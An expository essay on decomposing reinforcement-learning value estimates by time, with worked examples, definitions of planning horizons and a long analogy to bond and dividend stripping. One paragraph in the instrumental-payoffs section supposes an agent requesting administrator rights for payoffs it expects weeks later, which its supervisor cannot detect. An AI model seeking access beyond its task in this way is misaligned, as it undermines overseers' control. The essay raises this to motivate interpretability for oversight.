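# Reading an agent's planning horizon from value estimates split by time

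## What a value estimate hides and what "planning horizon" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards. At each time step, the agent observes its situation (its state), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. A robot vacuum cleaner might get +1 for each patch of dirt and −50 for running its battery flat. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead. This prediction, the value estimate, is a single number that combines a reward due at the next step with a reward due in five hundred steps.

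Splitting a value estimate by time gives a reward curve, which shows the expected reward at each future step. We might use this curve to measure how far ahead an agent plans, and perhaps to detect actions that lead to reward later, through something the agent acquires first. Whether this works depends a good deal on what we mean by planning.

### The agent and its value estimate

The part of the agent that chooses actions is its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The designer also picks a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. Write r₀ for the reward that follows the present action and rₜ for the one that arrives t steps later. The value of a state s is then

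V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the future might go. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, give the standard form of this definition, in which the average assumes that the agent goes on following a particular policy. So value belongs to a state and a policy together. (The same chess position is worth more to a master than to a beginner.) A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards, and it allows a comparison between actions.

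Some agents, such as the Atari-playing DQN, take the action with the highest Q. Others train a separate policy, and a component called the critic produces value estimates that guide the policy's training.

When the policy and the value estimate are separate outputs, they can disagree, and the value estimate can reflect foresight that the chosen move does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which has one output for moves and another for the likely result of the game. They collected puzzles in which the network's middle layers had settled on the winning move but its final move output chose a different one. In 97.0% of these, the value output still rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen move.

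An agent has to learn its value estimates from experience, usually by some form of temporal-difference learning. After each step from a state s to a next state s′, with reward r, the agent makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α, the step size, sets how far to move. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a drive home, where the "reward" is minutes elapsed and there is no discounting. Leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10, so 20 would have been a better guess, and with α = ½ the estimate for the highway exit moves from 15 to 17.5. The driver has not had to get home to learn this.

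Training a prediction on a later prediction is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step, but an error in the later prediction can carry over to the earlier one.

### From the terms to the sum, and not back

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the things summed depend on one another. Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation, and it is all the theory that splitting a value by time requires:

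V(s) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

A value estimate can be written as a sum of expected future rewards, with one discounted term for each future step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) prove this equality in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, for bounded rewards and γ below 1, by separating out one reward at a time. The terms form the discounted reward curve, and dividing each by its γᵗ gives the undiscounted curve. A bond's price is a similar sum over dated payments, so finance has tools for analysing such sums.

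The same paper has a small example of what the sum conceals. A drone can fly up, to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down, past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the value of flying up is 3.26 and the value of flying down is 3.52. The numbers look like two versions of much the same prospect. Split by step, with discounting applied, they are

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

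Both routes pay 4 points in the end. The down route wins only because its points start arriving sooner.

Anyone with the two lists can add them up, but nobody can recover a list from the 3.26 alone. At γ = 0.95, a chest of 4 points four steps away produces 3.26, but so does a reward of 3.26 right now, a reward of 0.163 at every step forever, and infinitely many other reward schedules. Recovering the reward curve therefore requires extra information, such as a network trained to predict the separate terms or a set of value estimates made with different discount factors.

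### Three quantities under one name

"Planning horizon" can mean the delay beyond which an agent stops caring about reward, the delay beyond which it can no longer predict reward, or the delay of the rewards that determine its present choice. These three delays can differ greatly within a single agent.

The discount horizon measures how far ahead the agent values rewards, and it depends only on γ. The usual formula is 1/(1−γ), which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the total weight is the same as if the agent counted 100 steps in full and ignored the rest. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) also interprets γ as the chance at each step that the episode continues. An agent with a 1% chance of being cut off at every step lasts 100 steps on average.

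But a reward at step 100 still keeps 37% of its weight, so step 100 is not a cutoff. The half-life, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that includes all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. So 69, 100 and 459 are all reasonable discount horizons for the same agent, and a large enough reward beyond any of them still affects the value estimate (1,000 points at a delay of 459 steps count for about 10).

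Designers also tune the discount horizon for performance. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained simple agents with ten different values of γ to gather forty rewards scattered around two centres on a grid. The best γ was 0.938, a discount horizon of about 16 steps, when the rewards lay close together, and 0.969, or about 32 steps, when they were more spread out. An agent with γ = 1 has an infinite discount horizon by the formula, but it may still be unable to predict what happens two steps ahead.

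The forecast horizon is the longest delay at which the agent's reward predictions still beat a simple baseline. The idea comes from forecasting. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a paper on air pollution, considers seven lead times and defines the horizon as the longest one at which a model outperforms "persistence", the guess that conditions stay as they are. Under this definition, a model that beats persistence at leads 1, 2 and 7 but loses in between gets a horizon of 7, so it is wise to look at every delay and not only the last success.

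Weather forecasters often use a harder baseline, the long-run average for the season. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that GEFS, an established forecasting system, typically stops beating that average after one to two weeks for surface conditions. It also notes that conventional systems keep issuing forecasts that depart from the average long after the departures have stopped being informative. The same could easily happen with a reward curve, whose entries at long delays will have some shape even past the forecast horizon, where that shape is uninformative.

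The decision horizon is the shortest look-ahead from which the preferred action stays the same however much further one looks. Samiei and colleagues give a toy problem that shows it well, though they use it to make a point about γ. Going left pays 10 at once. Going right pays 0, then 50, then −50. The running totals, with discounting applied, are:

| Rewards counted | Left | Right, γ = 0.5 | Right, γ = 0.9 |
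|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

With γ = 0.5, the choice settles on right once two rewards are counted, so the decision horizon is two steps. With γ = 0.9, the choice switches from left to right, then back to left once the third reward is counted, so the decision horizon is three steps.

In a second problem from the same paper, going left again gives a reward of 10 immediately, and going right leads to a reward of 200 four steps later. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a discount horizon of 100 steps but a decision horizon of five, because nothing after the reward of 200 affects the choice. Suppose the agent's critic is half trained, and its predictions beat the baseline only up to a delay of two steps. Its forecast horizon is then shorter than the decision horizon, so the agent's preference for either branch is a guess.

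These terms vary across fields. Operations researchers have studied the third quantity for decades under the name "forecast horizon". *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024), which deals with when to charge and discharge energy storage, distinguishes three horizons. The "decision horizon" is the period for which the operator commits to a schedule. The "planning horizon" is the longer window over which the operator solves the problem. A planning horizon counts as a "forecast horizon" if no later prices could make the committed part of the schedule a mistake. The paper also shows that a forecast horizon need not exist. In *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021), the horizon is the smallest look-ahead beyond which the first decision no longer changes, which is closer to the sense used here.

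*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes an "effective planning window", the shortest look-ahead that yields optimal actions. This is stricter than a decision horizon, which requires only a stable preference in one situation, because the window must be long enough to give the right action throughout an environment. The paper uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, a measure of how hard an environment is to learn. That measure is unrelated to 1/(1−γ), which Samiei and colleagues also call the effective horizon.

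### Simulated futures and stored values

An agent's value estimates can include rewards far in the future even if the agent never imagines what would follow from each option. So none of the three horizons shows that an agent thinks ahead in that ordinary sense.

An agent repeatedly walks a corridor of ten rooms and gets a prize of 1 for leaving the last one. All its values start at zero, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. On the first walk, only the tenth room's value changes, to 1. On the second, the ninth room's value becomes 0.99, because the room after it now has a value. Each further walk gives a value to one more room, and after ten walks the first room's value is 0.91. This is the correct value for a prize nine steps away, and a reward curve learned in the same way for the first room would correctly show a spike at a delay of nine. The agent learned the room values by updating ten stored numbers,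 without a map and without imagining future steps.

An agent that plans would keep a model of the corridor and work out the value when it needed it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off psychologists see between looking up a stored value, which takes little computation but is inflexible, and searching through a model, which takes a lot of computation but adapts quickly. Experimenters have long used this difference to tell the two apart in animals, with a method called devaluation. They make an outcome less attractive, for instance by feeding the animal until it is full, and see whether its choices change. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, goal-directed choice adapts quickly to such a change, while habit needs new experience of the reward first.

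One could test this in the corridor by removing the prize and placing the agent in the tenth room. An agent that plans from a model would then stop expecting a prize from any room in the corridor. An agent with stored values would lower its value for only the tenth room, so if it were placed back at the start, it would head for the prize again despite having seen that it was gone.

How an agent was built does not settle whether it plans or relies on stored values. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent with no explicit model of its world, trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. From the network's internal activity, they could decode where the agent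 was going to push each box and watch it drop a route that turned out to be blocked. When they altered those internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent had learned to plan, even though agents of its type supposedly rely on stored values.

Successor representations, which Sion (2026) discusses in *Before the Choice*, are one halfway case. They store predictions of the states an agent will visit, so the agent can choose flexibly without simulating each path at the moment of decision. Sion concludes that behaviour sensitive to the future is not enough to establish that an agent simulates the future, and this seems to me to hold for reward curves too. A long curve is evidence of long-range expectations, but finding out how the agent formed them takes another kind of test, such as devaluation or the interventions on the Sokoban agent.

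### Payoffs that depend on getting something first

Someone who pays for driving lessons gives up money and free evenings for months. Neither the lessons nor the licence earns anything directly, but the licence makes it possible to take a job that requires driving. The wages from that job are an instrumental payoff of the lessons, meaning a reward that an action brings only by way of something it secures first. Without the licence, even good lessons would not lead to those wages.

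For an AI system, the thing secured might be a password, a larger budget or permission to run code on more machines. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers asks for administrator rights because its value estimate is higher for asking than for carrying on without them. The supervisor who has to approve the request can see that difference, but not whether the extra reward comes from finishing tonight's repair or from something the agent expects to do with those rights three weeks later. Klissarov and colleagues expect that interpreting the decisions of powerful agents will be a key part of keeping them aligned with what people want. The timing also matters because the supervisor can easily refuse the request now, but may find it hard to take access back once the agent has used it.

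A late payoff is not necessarily instrumental, though. The drone also reaches its treasure chest late, after four steps with no reward, but it picks up nothing on the way that it needs to open the chest.

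## How finance splits prices by maturity

A bond price has the same drawback as a value estimate: it puts payments due on different dates into one number. A five-year government bond may pay interest (the coupon) every year and return the sum borrowed at the end, and the buyer pays one price for the lot. Bond analysts have long experience of splitting such prices by date, a procedure called stripping, and of the ways it goes wrong. (Finance textbooks often call it bootstrapping, which has nothing to do with the bootstrapping in temporal-difference learning.)

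### Stripping a curve by hand

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end of its life, so its price per dollar of payment is what a dollar due on that date is worth today. The discount curve lists these prices for every date: d₁ for a dollar due in one year, d₂ for a dollar due in two, and so on. These prices discount future payments as γ, γ² and γ³ discount future rewards in a value estimate, except that the market sets them and they need not shrink by the same factor each year.

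People often convert the discount curve into interest rates. The yield for n years is the constant annual rate that would produce dₙ, and the yield curve plots it against maturity. The forward rate is the rate for a single future year, agreed today, and equals dₙ₋₁/dₙ − 1. A long yield is roughly an average of the forward rates over those years, so it hides the differences between them. For example, Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2007) note in *The U.S. Treasury yield curve* that the ten-year yield combines near-term forward rates, which tend to follow expectations about monetary policy, with distant ones, which depend on more persistent factors and on attitudes to risk.

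If governments sold zero-coupon bonds for every date, anyone could read off the curve. They mostly sell coupon bonds, so the analyst starts with the shortest bond and works outwards. Suppose a one-year zero-coupon bond that pays 100 costs 96. Then d₁ = 0.96. A two-year bond with a 5% annual coupon costs 101, and pays 5 after one year and 105 after two. The first payment is worth 5 × 0.96 = 4.80 today. The remaining 96.20 must be the value of the 105, so

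d₂ = (101 − 4.80)/105 = 0.9162

and the forward rate for the second year is 0.96/0.9162 − 1, or 4.78%. A three-year bond with the same coupon, also priced at 101, then gives d₃ = 0.8726 and a forward rate of 5.00% for the third year.

Now raise the price of the two-year bond by half a point, to 101.50, and leave everything else alone.

| | Two-year bond at 101 | Two-year bond at 101.50 |
|---|---|---|
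| Rate for the first year | 4.17% | 4.17% |
| Forward rate, second year | 4.78% | 4.24% |
| Forward rate, third year | 5.00% | 5.57% |
| Three-year yield | 4.65% | 4.66% |

A price change of about 0.5% lowers the second year's forward rate by more than a tenth and raises the third year's by a similar amount, while the three-year yield hardly changes. An error that barely affects the total can therefore badly distort how it is split over time. For the same reason, an agent's value estimates can look accurate overall even if their timing is wrong.

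Liu and Wu (2020), in *Reconstructing the Yield Curve*, describe the same problem with real bonds. Imprecise discounts for the first year misprice the early coupons of an eighteen-month bond. That error carries into the eighteen-month discount, then into the two-year discount, and so on up the curve.

### Controlling the noise

Real markets also supply too few prices to determine the discount at every maturity. On a given day, there are about 300 US Treasury securities from which to estimate some 10,000 discounts, one for each day of the next thirty years (Filipović, Pelger and Ye, 2022, *Stripping the Discount Curve*). Infinitely many curves fit the prices, so every method has to assume something about the curve's shape.

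Eugene Fama and Robert Bliss published the best-known version of exact stripping in 1987. It applies the hand calculation above bond by bond, holding the forward rate constant between one maturity and the next. The method assumes the prices are correct, so any error in them carries over into the forward rates. Their published series covers only maturities of one to five years, and Liu and Wu point out that a later attempt to extend it to longer and more closely spaced maturities produced large measurement errors.

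Charles Nelson and Andrew Siegel went to the other extreme and assumed a formula for the whole curve, which Lars Svensson later extended. The forward rate n years ahead is

f(n) = β₀ + β₁e^(−n/τ₁) + β₂(n/τ₁)e^(−n/τ₁) + β₃(n/τ₂)e^(−n/τ₂)

The curve starts at β₀ + β₁ and approaches β₀ in the far future, and each of the last two terms can add one hump. Because only six parameters are fitted to hundreds of bonds, one odd price has little effect on the curve. But the formula cannot show a third hump if the true curve has one.

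Gürkaynak and colleagues fitted this formula to daily US prices going back to 1961. They did not count every price error equally, because half a point means much more on a six-month bond than on a thirty-year one. They divided by each bond's duration. Macaulay duration is the average wait for a bond's payments, with each payment weighted by its share of the price. Of the two-year bond's 101, the first year contributes 4.80 and the second 96.20, so its duration is

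(1 × 4.80 + 2 × 96.20)/101 = 1.95 years

Divided by one plus the yield, duration also gives the approximate percentage fall in price when the yield rises by one percentage point, here about 1.87%. Weighting by the inverse of duration therefore turns price errors into something close to yield errors. (The same average can turn a reward curve into a horizon.)

The formula Gürkaynak and colleagues used fits well over the middle maturities and much worse at the shortest and longest. They left out Treasury bills and securities with less than three months to run, because those prices often behave oddly, so the formula has to extrapolate the short end. For maturities under a year, Liu and Wu found average errors as high as 7 percentage points of annualised yield in places, which their own method reduced to 0.2. Their method averages information from bonds with nearby maturities, using a narrow window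 where bonds are plentiful and a wider one where they are scarce. On bonds held out of the fit, its average pricing error was 49% lower than the formula's.

Smoothing too much can also change what researchers conclude. Liu and Wu repeated a test of whether long bond prices fluctuate more than a standard no-arbitrage model allows. A ratio of 1 in this test means no excess fluctuation. For thirty-year bonds, the ratio was 1.62 with the Gürkaynak curve and 2.37 with Liu and Wu's.

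Splines fall between exact stripping and a single formula. They join short polynomial pieces into one curve, and a smoothing spline adds a penalty for bending. According to a survey that Filipović and colleagues reproduce, the central banks of Japan and the United Kingdom used smoothing splines in 2005, while those of Germany and Spain used Svensson's formula. Gürkaynak and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose. A trader looking for a mispriced bond wants a flexible curve, while a macroeconomist may prefer a less flexible one.

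The kernel method of Filipović and colleagues makes the trade-off explicit. It looks for the discount curve g that minimises

Σ ωᵢ(Pᵢ − Cᵢg)² + λ∫[δg′(x)² + (1 − δ)g″(x)²]e^(αx) dx

The first part is a sum, weighted by ωᵢ, of the squared gaps between each bond's price Pᵢ and the value of its payments Cᵢ under the curve g. The second part penalises slope (g′) and curvature (g″) at each maturity x. The method assumes that g starts at 1 and is twice differentiable, which allows far more shapes than six parameters do. The problem has exactly one solution, which a short matrix formula gives.

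The analyst chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, by checking predictions for bonds left out of the fit. With the other settings at δ = 0 and α = 0.05, the average error was 8.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of yield) at λ = 1. It rose to 11.4 at λ = 0.001, where the curve follows the noise, and to 11.1 at λ = 100, where the curve is too stiff. The 2025 version of *Stripping the Discount Curve* reports that, on US data from 1961 to 2020, its method had substantially smaller errors on held-out data than all the parametric and non-parametric alternatives it was compared with.

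Camenzind and Filipović (2024), in *Stripping the Swiss discount curve using kernel ridge regression*, repeated the exercise in the Swiss market, which is smaller and less liquid. The kernel curves beat those of the Swiss central bank and the Swiss insurance regulator on every error measure, in and out of sample. But none of the methods could give credible yields out to 100 years. Past the last usable bond, a curve is mostly an assumption, even if it looks smooth. The regulator's curve, for example, uses market data up to fifteen years and then moves towards a long-run rate that the regulator sets, which fell from 2.9% for 2015 to 1.95% for 2022.

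### How far the analogy holds

In matrix form, the three bonds above give

(96, 101, 101) = C × (d₁, d₂, d₃)

where the rows of C are the payments: (100, 0, 0), (5, 105, 0) and (5, 5, 105). The contracts fix C, the market supplies the prices, and the analyst solves for the discounts.

A value estimate reverses which of these quantities is known and which is unknown. The designer has usually chosen γ, so the analyst knows the discounts and solves for the expected rewards. One value estimate gives only one equation, so nobody could recover the drone's route from 3.26 alone. Values for the same state and policy at several discount factors would give more equations, each with its own row of weights (1, γ, γ², …). In both problems, the analyst has a matrix and a list of totals, and solves for the unknown vector that gives those totals when multiplied by the matrix.

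Stripping can start at the top of the bond matrix and work down, because the first bond involves only one date and each later bond adds one more. The agent's matrix has no such easy first step, because every row includes every delay.

The smoothness assumption also doesn't carry over. A dollar due in 730 days should be worth almost the same as a dollar due in 731, so a jagged discount curve is probably wrong, but an accurate reward curve can be jagged. The drone's curve for the treasure chest is a single spike, and a penalty on curvature would spread it over the neighbouring steps. The smoothed curve might look more plausible, but it would be wrong about when the drone expects the reward, which is what the curve is meant to show.

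### Dividend strips and the two unknowns

Shares resemble an agent's rewards more closely, because nobody knows the payments in advance. Filipović and Willems (2019), in *A Term Structure Model for Dividends and Interest Rates*, note that a share includes a claim to all the dividends paid over its lifetime. A dividend strip is a claim to the dividends from a single period. Without a speculative bubble, the strip prices for all future periods add up to the share price, just as the entries of a discounted reward curve add up to a value estimate.

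Investors can now trade the dividends of particular years directly. They have traded dividend swaps since 2001, and the exchange Eurex launched futures on the dividends of the Euro Stoxx 50 index in late 2008. Where no such market exists, one can construct a strip from options, as Jules van Binsbergen, Michael Brandt and Ralph Koijen did for the US S&P 500 index in a 2012 paper.

Buying a call option (the right to buy at a set price, the strike) and selling a put option (which gives someone else the right to sell at that price) amounts to agreeing to buy the index at the strike when the options expire. It costs less than holding the index today partly because the option trader misses the dividends paid in the meantime. So

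value of dividends until expiry = index + put − call − discounted strike

If the index and the strike price are both 1,000, the one-year discount factor is 0.96, a one-year put costs 60 and a one-year call costs 80, then the coming year's dividends are worth 1,000 + 60 − 80 − (0.96 × 1,000) = 20.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that claims on near-term dividends had earned higher average returns than the index itself, whereas several leading theories implied the opposite. Critics soon questioned the measurement. Boguth, Carlson, Fisher and Simutin argued that small errors can inflate the measured returns, because the strip's price, like the forward rates in the table, is a small quantity calculated as the difference between large ones. In the example, an index quote that is 1 point (0.1%) too high raises the strip's price by 5%. Florian Schulz pointed to the taxes that investors pay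 on dividends. Bansal, Miller, Song and Yaron used traded strips and found that near-term claims had the higher expected returns in recessions but the lower ones in expansions.

Even a perfectly measured strip price is not enough to work out both the dividend investors expect and the rate at which they discount it. The price of a one-year strip is the expected dividend divided by one plus the discount rate, so a price of 90 could mean that investors expect 94.50 and discount at 5%, or that they expect 99 and discount at 10%.

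In *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, Li and Wang (2023) divide the value of the whole US market by the price of the next year's dividends. The ratio was 175 years in March 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble, and 46 years in March 2009. If the price of each year's dividends is a constant fraction of the price of the previous year's, this ratio equals the Macaulay duration and has the same form as the discount horizon 1/(1−γ). The ratio may have been high in 2000 because investors expected very fast growth or because they required very little return on distant dividends.

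Li and Wang favour the second explanation, but they need evidence from outside the prices to support it. Analysts' forecasts help to explain 73% of the variation in the next year's earnings growth, but Li and Wang's best model explains only 8% for the second year and 7% for the third. They argue that if the market has so little information about growth beyond a year, changes in the ratio must come from the discount rate. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on analysts' forecasts being a fair guide to what investors believe.

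The price of an uncertain payment also reflects attitudes to risk. Prices are averages under "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to outcomes that investors dread, so the price of a dividend future is not simply a forecast of the dividend. Lewis (2020), in *Option-based Equity Risk Premiums*, converts option prices into real-world expectations by assuming a single number for investors' risk aversion. Lewis estimates this number at 3, give or take 0.5, from past returns, and notes that eleven earlier studies produced values from 0 to 55.

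An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's value estimates are easier to interpret than market prices, because the agent averages over outcomes without adding weight to the bad ones and its designer can look up the discount factor γ. Outsiders who don't know γ can't separate expected reward from discounting. For example, a discounted entry of 0.5 at a delay of ten steps means an expected reward of 0.55 if γ is 0.99, but 1.43 if γ is 0.9.

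### Consistency from one step to the next

Stripping assumes no arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose two-year zero-coupon bonds sold at 93 per 100 instead of the 91.62 implied by the coupon bond. A trader could buy the coupon bond for 101, sell its two payments separately for 4.80 and 97.65, and keep 1.45. Enough trades like this would make the prices consistent again.

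No-arbitrage also limits how the forward curve can move. If everyone knew future interest rates, today's forward rate for the second year would have to equal next year's one-year rate, and each point on the curve would slide one place towards the present as a year passed. David Heath, Robert Jarrow and Andrew Morton showed that when future rates are uncertain, the expected change in the curve under risk-neutral probabilities is this slide plus a correction that depends on how much rates fluctuate.

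Popular curve families can fit each day's prices well and still fail this condition. Filipović proved in 1999 that no nontrivial arbitrage-free model of this type keeps the curve within the Nelson–Siegel or Svensson family from day to day. In *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Methods for Modelling the Discount Curve*, Celary, Krühner and Eksi (2025) fit market data using only the discount curves that no-arbitrage allows in their setting, which are made from polynomials and exponentials.

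For an agent, the corresponding condition follows from the rules of averages and needs no market. Write c(s, k) for the undiscounted reward that the agent expects k steps after state s. If the agent's policy stays fixed, then for every delay k of at least 1,

c(s, k) = E[c(s′, k − 1)]

where s′ is the next state. The curve now, shifted one step towards the present, must equal the expected curve at the next step. With discounted entries, the right-hand side needs an extra factor of γ.

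An agent's curves at successive steps need to agree only on average. Suppose an agent has an even chance of moving to a state where 10 points arrive two steps later or to one where nothing arrives. Its curve should show 5 points at a delay of three. One step later, the curve will show either 10 or 0 at a delay of two, and both are consistent with the earlier 5. A fair check compares the earlier curve with the average of the later curves over many next steps from the same state.

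The shift test is stricter than the usual test of a value estimate, which checks only whether V(s) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected next value. For example, the drone's route past the four coins is worth 3.52 at γ = 0.95. A critic that put all 3.52 at a delay of one step would pass the usual test as long as the next value was right, but it would fail the shift test at all four delays where coins arrive.

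A curve can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a curve of zeros in every state satisfies the shift condition. But if the entry for the immediate reward is right in every state the agent might reach, and the shift condition holds at every delay, then the whole curve is right, because each entry traces back step by step to an immediate reward. Traders have a reason to find and remove inconsistencies in bond prices, while those in an agent's reward curve will stay until someone checks for them or training removes them.

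## Training a network to forecast reward step by step

The most direct way to find out when an agent expects reward is to change what its network outputs. An ordinary value network outputs one number for each action. Towers and colleagues propose Temporal Reward Decomposition, in which the network outputs a list for each action, containing the expected reward at each of the next N steps and a tail bin for all later reward. Every entry includes discounting, so the entries add up to the usual value estimate, and the agent can still pick the action with the highest total.

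The drone's two lists from earlier have this form, with γ = 0.95 and N = 4. The last number in each list is the tail bin, which here holds only one step's reward because no reward arrives more than four steps later.

### How the entries learn from one another

The network learns the list by temporal-difference learning. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, where a′ is the action with the highest total. Write q₀, q₁ and so on for the separate entries, L for the last of them and T for the tail bin. The targets are

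- q₀(s, a) → r
- qᵢ(s, a) → γqᵢ₋₁(s′, a′) for every later separate entry
- T(s, a) → γ[L(s′, a′) + T(s′, a′)]

and training shrinks the squared gap between each entry and its own target. This turns the shift-consistency condition into a training rule.

One step along the lower route, for example, the drone is about to collect the first of four coins, and its list is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. The target for the starting point is this list multiplied by 0.95 and moved one place later, with the reward for the first move, 0, put in front. This gives [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], which is the correct list for the starting point.

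Towers and colleagues tried training only the sum of the outputs, as in an ordinary agent, and found that the individual outputs did not converge to the right values. This is because the error in the total doesn't depend on how the total is split, so every output gets the same correction. If the drone's five outputs for flying down were free-standing numbers that started at zero, they would rise together and stop at 0.70 each. Their total would be correct, at 3.52, but they would not show when the reward was expected.

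### Forty steps of Atari

Towers and colleagues tested the method on DQN agents that other researchers had already trained to play Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a new network (the student) for each game, with help from the old one (the teacher). The student first learned from the teacher's stored experience for a million steps, while an extra term in the loss pulled its choices towards the teacher's, and then played for another four million steps. These are the average scores from one training run per game, with N = 25:

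| Game | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Splitting the value estimate did not make the agents worse at the games, though the students' higher scores may just reflect their extra training. Training ran at 248 steps per second, about 10% slower than the 274 of an ordinary DQN, and part of that slowdown came from consulting the teacher. Towers and colleagues had expected longer lists to need more training, but saw no such effect in the range they tried. They used N = 40 to study the curves.

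In one Space Invaders position, the curve peaks every eight or nine steps. The peaks at 6 and 15 steps are sharp, the third covers steps 23 and 24, and the fourth is spread over steps 30 to 40. In a Breakout position, the peaks come about 15 steps apart. In Ms. Pac-Man, they come about three steps apart and stay sharp until around step 25. This spacing fits the games, since a player can only shoot an alien or break a brick every so often.

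The height of a peak is the probability of scoring at that step. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and the games give whole-number rewards, so an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of scoring. Because of the clipping, the curve shows when points will arrive but not how many, so a pellet and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man look the same.

The smearing at longer delays could come from randomness in the game or from too little training, and Towers and colleagues don't determine which. They measured how well the students' totals matched the teachers' but judged the timing by eye. A student can match the total and still get the timing wrong, as the 0.70s above show. A stricter test would record when rewards actually arrive and compare each entry with a simple baseline, such as the average reward per step. That comparison would also give the forecast horizon.

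With separate entries, researchers can see which parts of the screen matter for rewards at different delays. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, a technique that traces one output of a network back to the image regions that most influenced it. In an early Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead and the bricks mattered more for the reward forty steps ahead. A sensible player would attend to the same things. But in a position near the end of an episode, the pattern reversed, with the ball important at forty steps and not at one. They could not explain the reversal, and a few hand-picked images can't show which pattern is typical.

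### How much ends up in the tail bin

These agents used γ = 0.99. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first N steps carry a share 1 − γᴺ of the value estimate, which is 33% for N = 40. The other 67% sits in the tail bin with no timing information. Reading a forty-step curve as the agent's whole outlook therefore leaves out most of the value estimate. Getting 90% of it into separate entries would take 230 entries.

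The network can cover the same number of steps with fewer entries if each entry covers several steps. Towers and colleagues call the number of steps per entry w. With w = 2 and N = 2, the drone's lists become [0, 0, 3.26] and [0.95, 1.76, 0.81]. Forty entries with w = 6 would reach 240 steps and cover 91% of the weight at γ = 0.99, but each entry would merge two of Ms. Pac-Man's rewards, which come every three steps.

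Wider bins also need different training data. A shift of one step would move only part of a bin's reward into its neighbour, and the list doesn't show which part. The targets therefore come from the state w steps later, plus the sum of the rewards collected in between. The actions during those w steps came from the policy the agent was using when it stored the data. If that policy was older or more random, the curve will partly reflect that policy's behaviour. This problem doesn't arise when w = 1, because the list already depends on the first action and a′ fixes the next one.

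### Subtracting values for neighbouring horizons

One can also learn running totals and subtract them. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate value Vₕ for the next h rewards only. Each value learns from the one below it:

Vₕ(s) ← Vₕ(s) + α[r + γVₕ₋₁(s′) − Vₕ(s)]

with V₀ = 0 everywhere. For the drone's lower route, V₁ to V₅ are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52. The gap between Vₕ and Vₕ₊₁ is the discounted reward expected at a delay of h, so subtracting neighbours gives back the reward curve.

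De Asis and colleagues mainly wanted stability. An ordinary value estimate is trained on its own predictions, and when a network learns this way from another policy's data, its errors can feed back and grow without limit. Fixed-horizon values avoid this feedback because each depends only on values for shorter horizons, down to one that is exactly zero. They tested the method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem where ordinary temporal-difference learning is known to diverge even though every reward is zero. In 1,000 runs with 100 horizons, the fixed-horizon values converged to the correct answer.

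They also trained one network with 64 outputs, one per horizon, to land a simulated spacecraft. Over 30 runs, the network improved more steadily than a DQN when neither had a target network, the slowly updated copy that usually keeps DQN stable. With γ = 1, the DQN diverged immediately.

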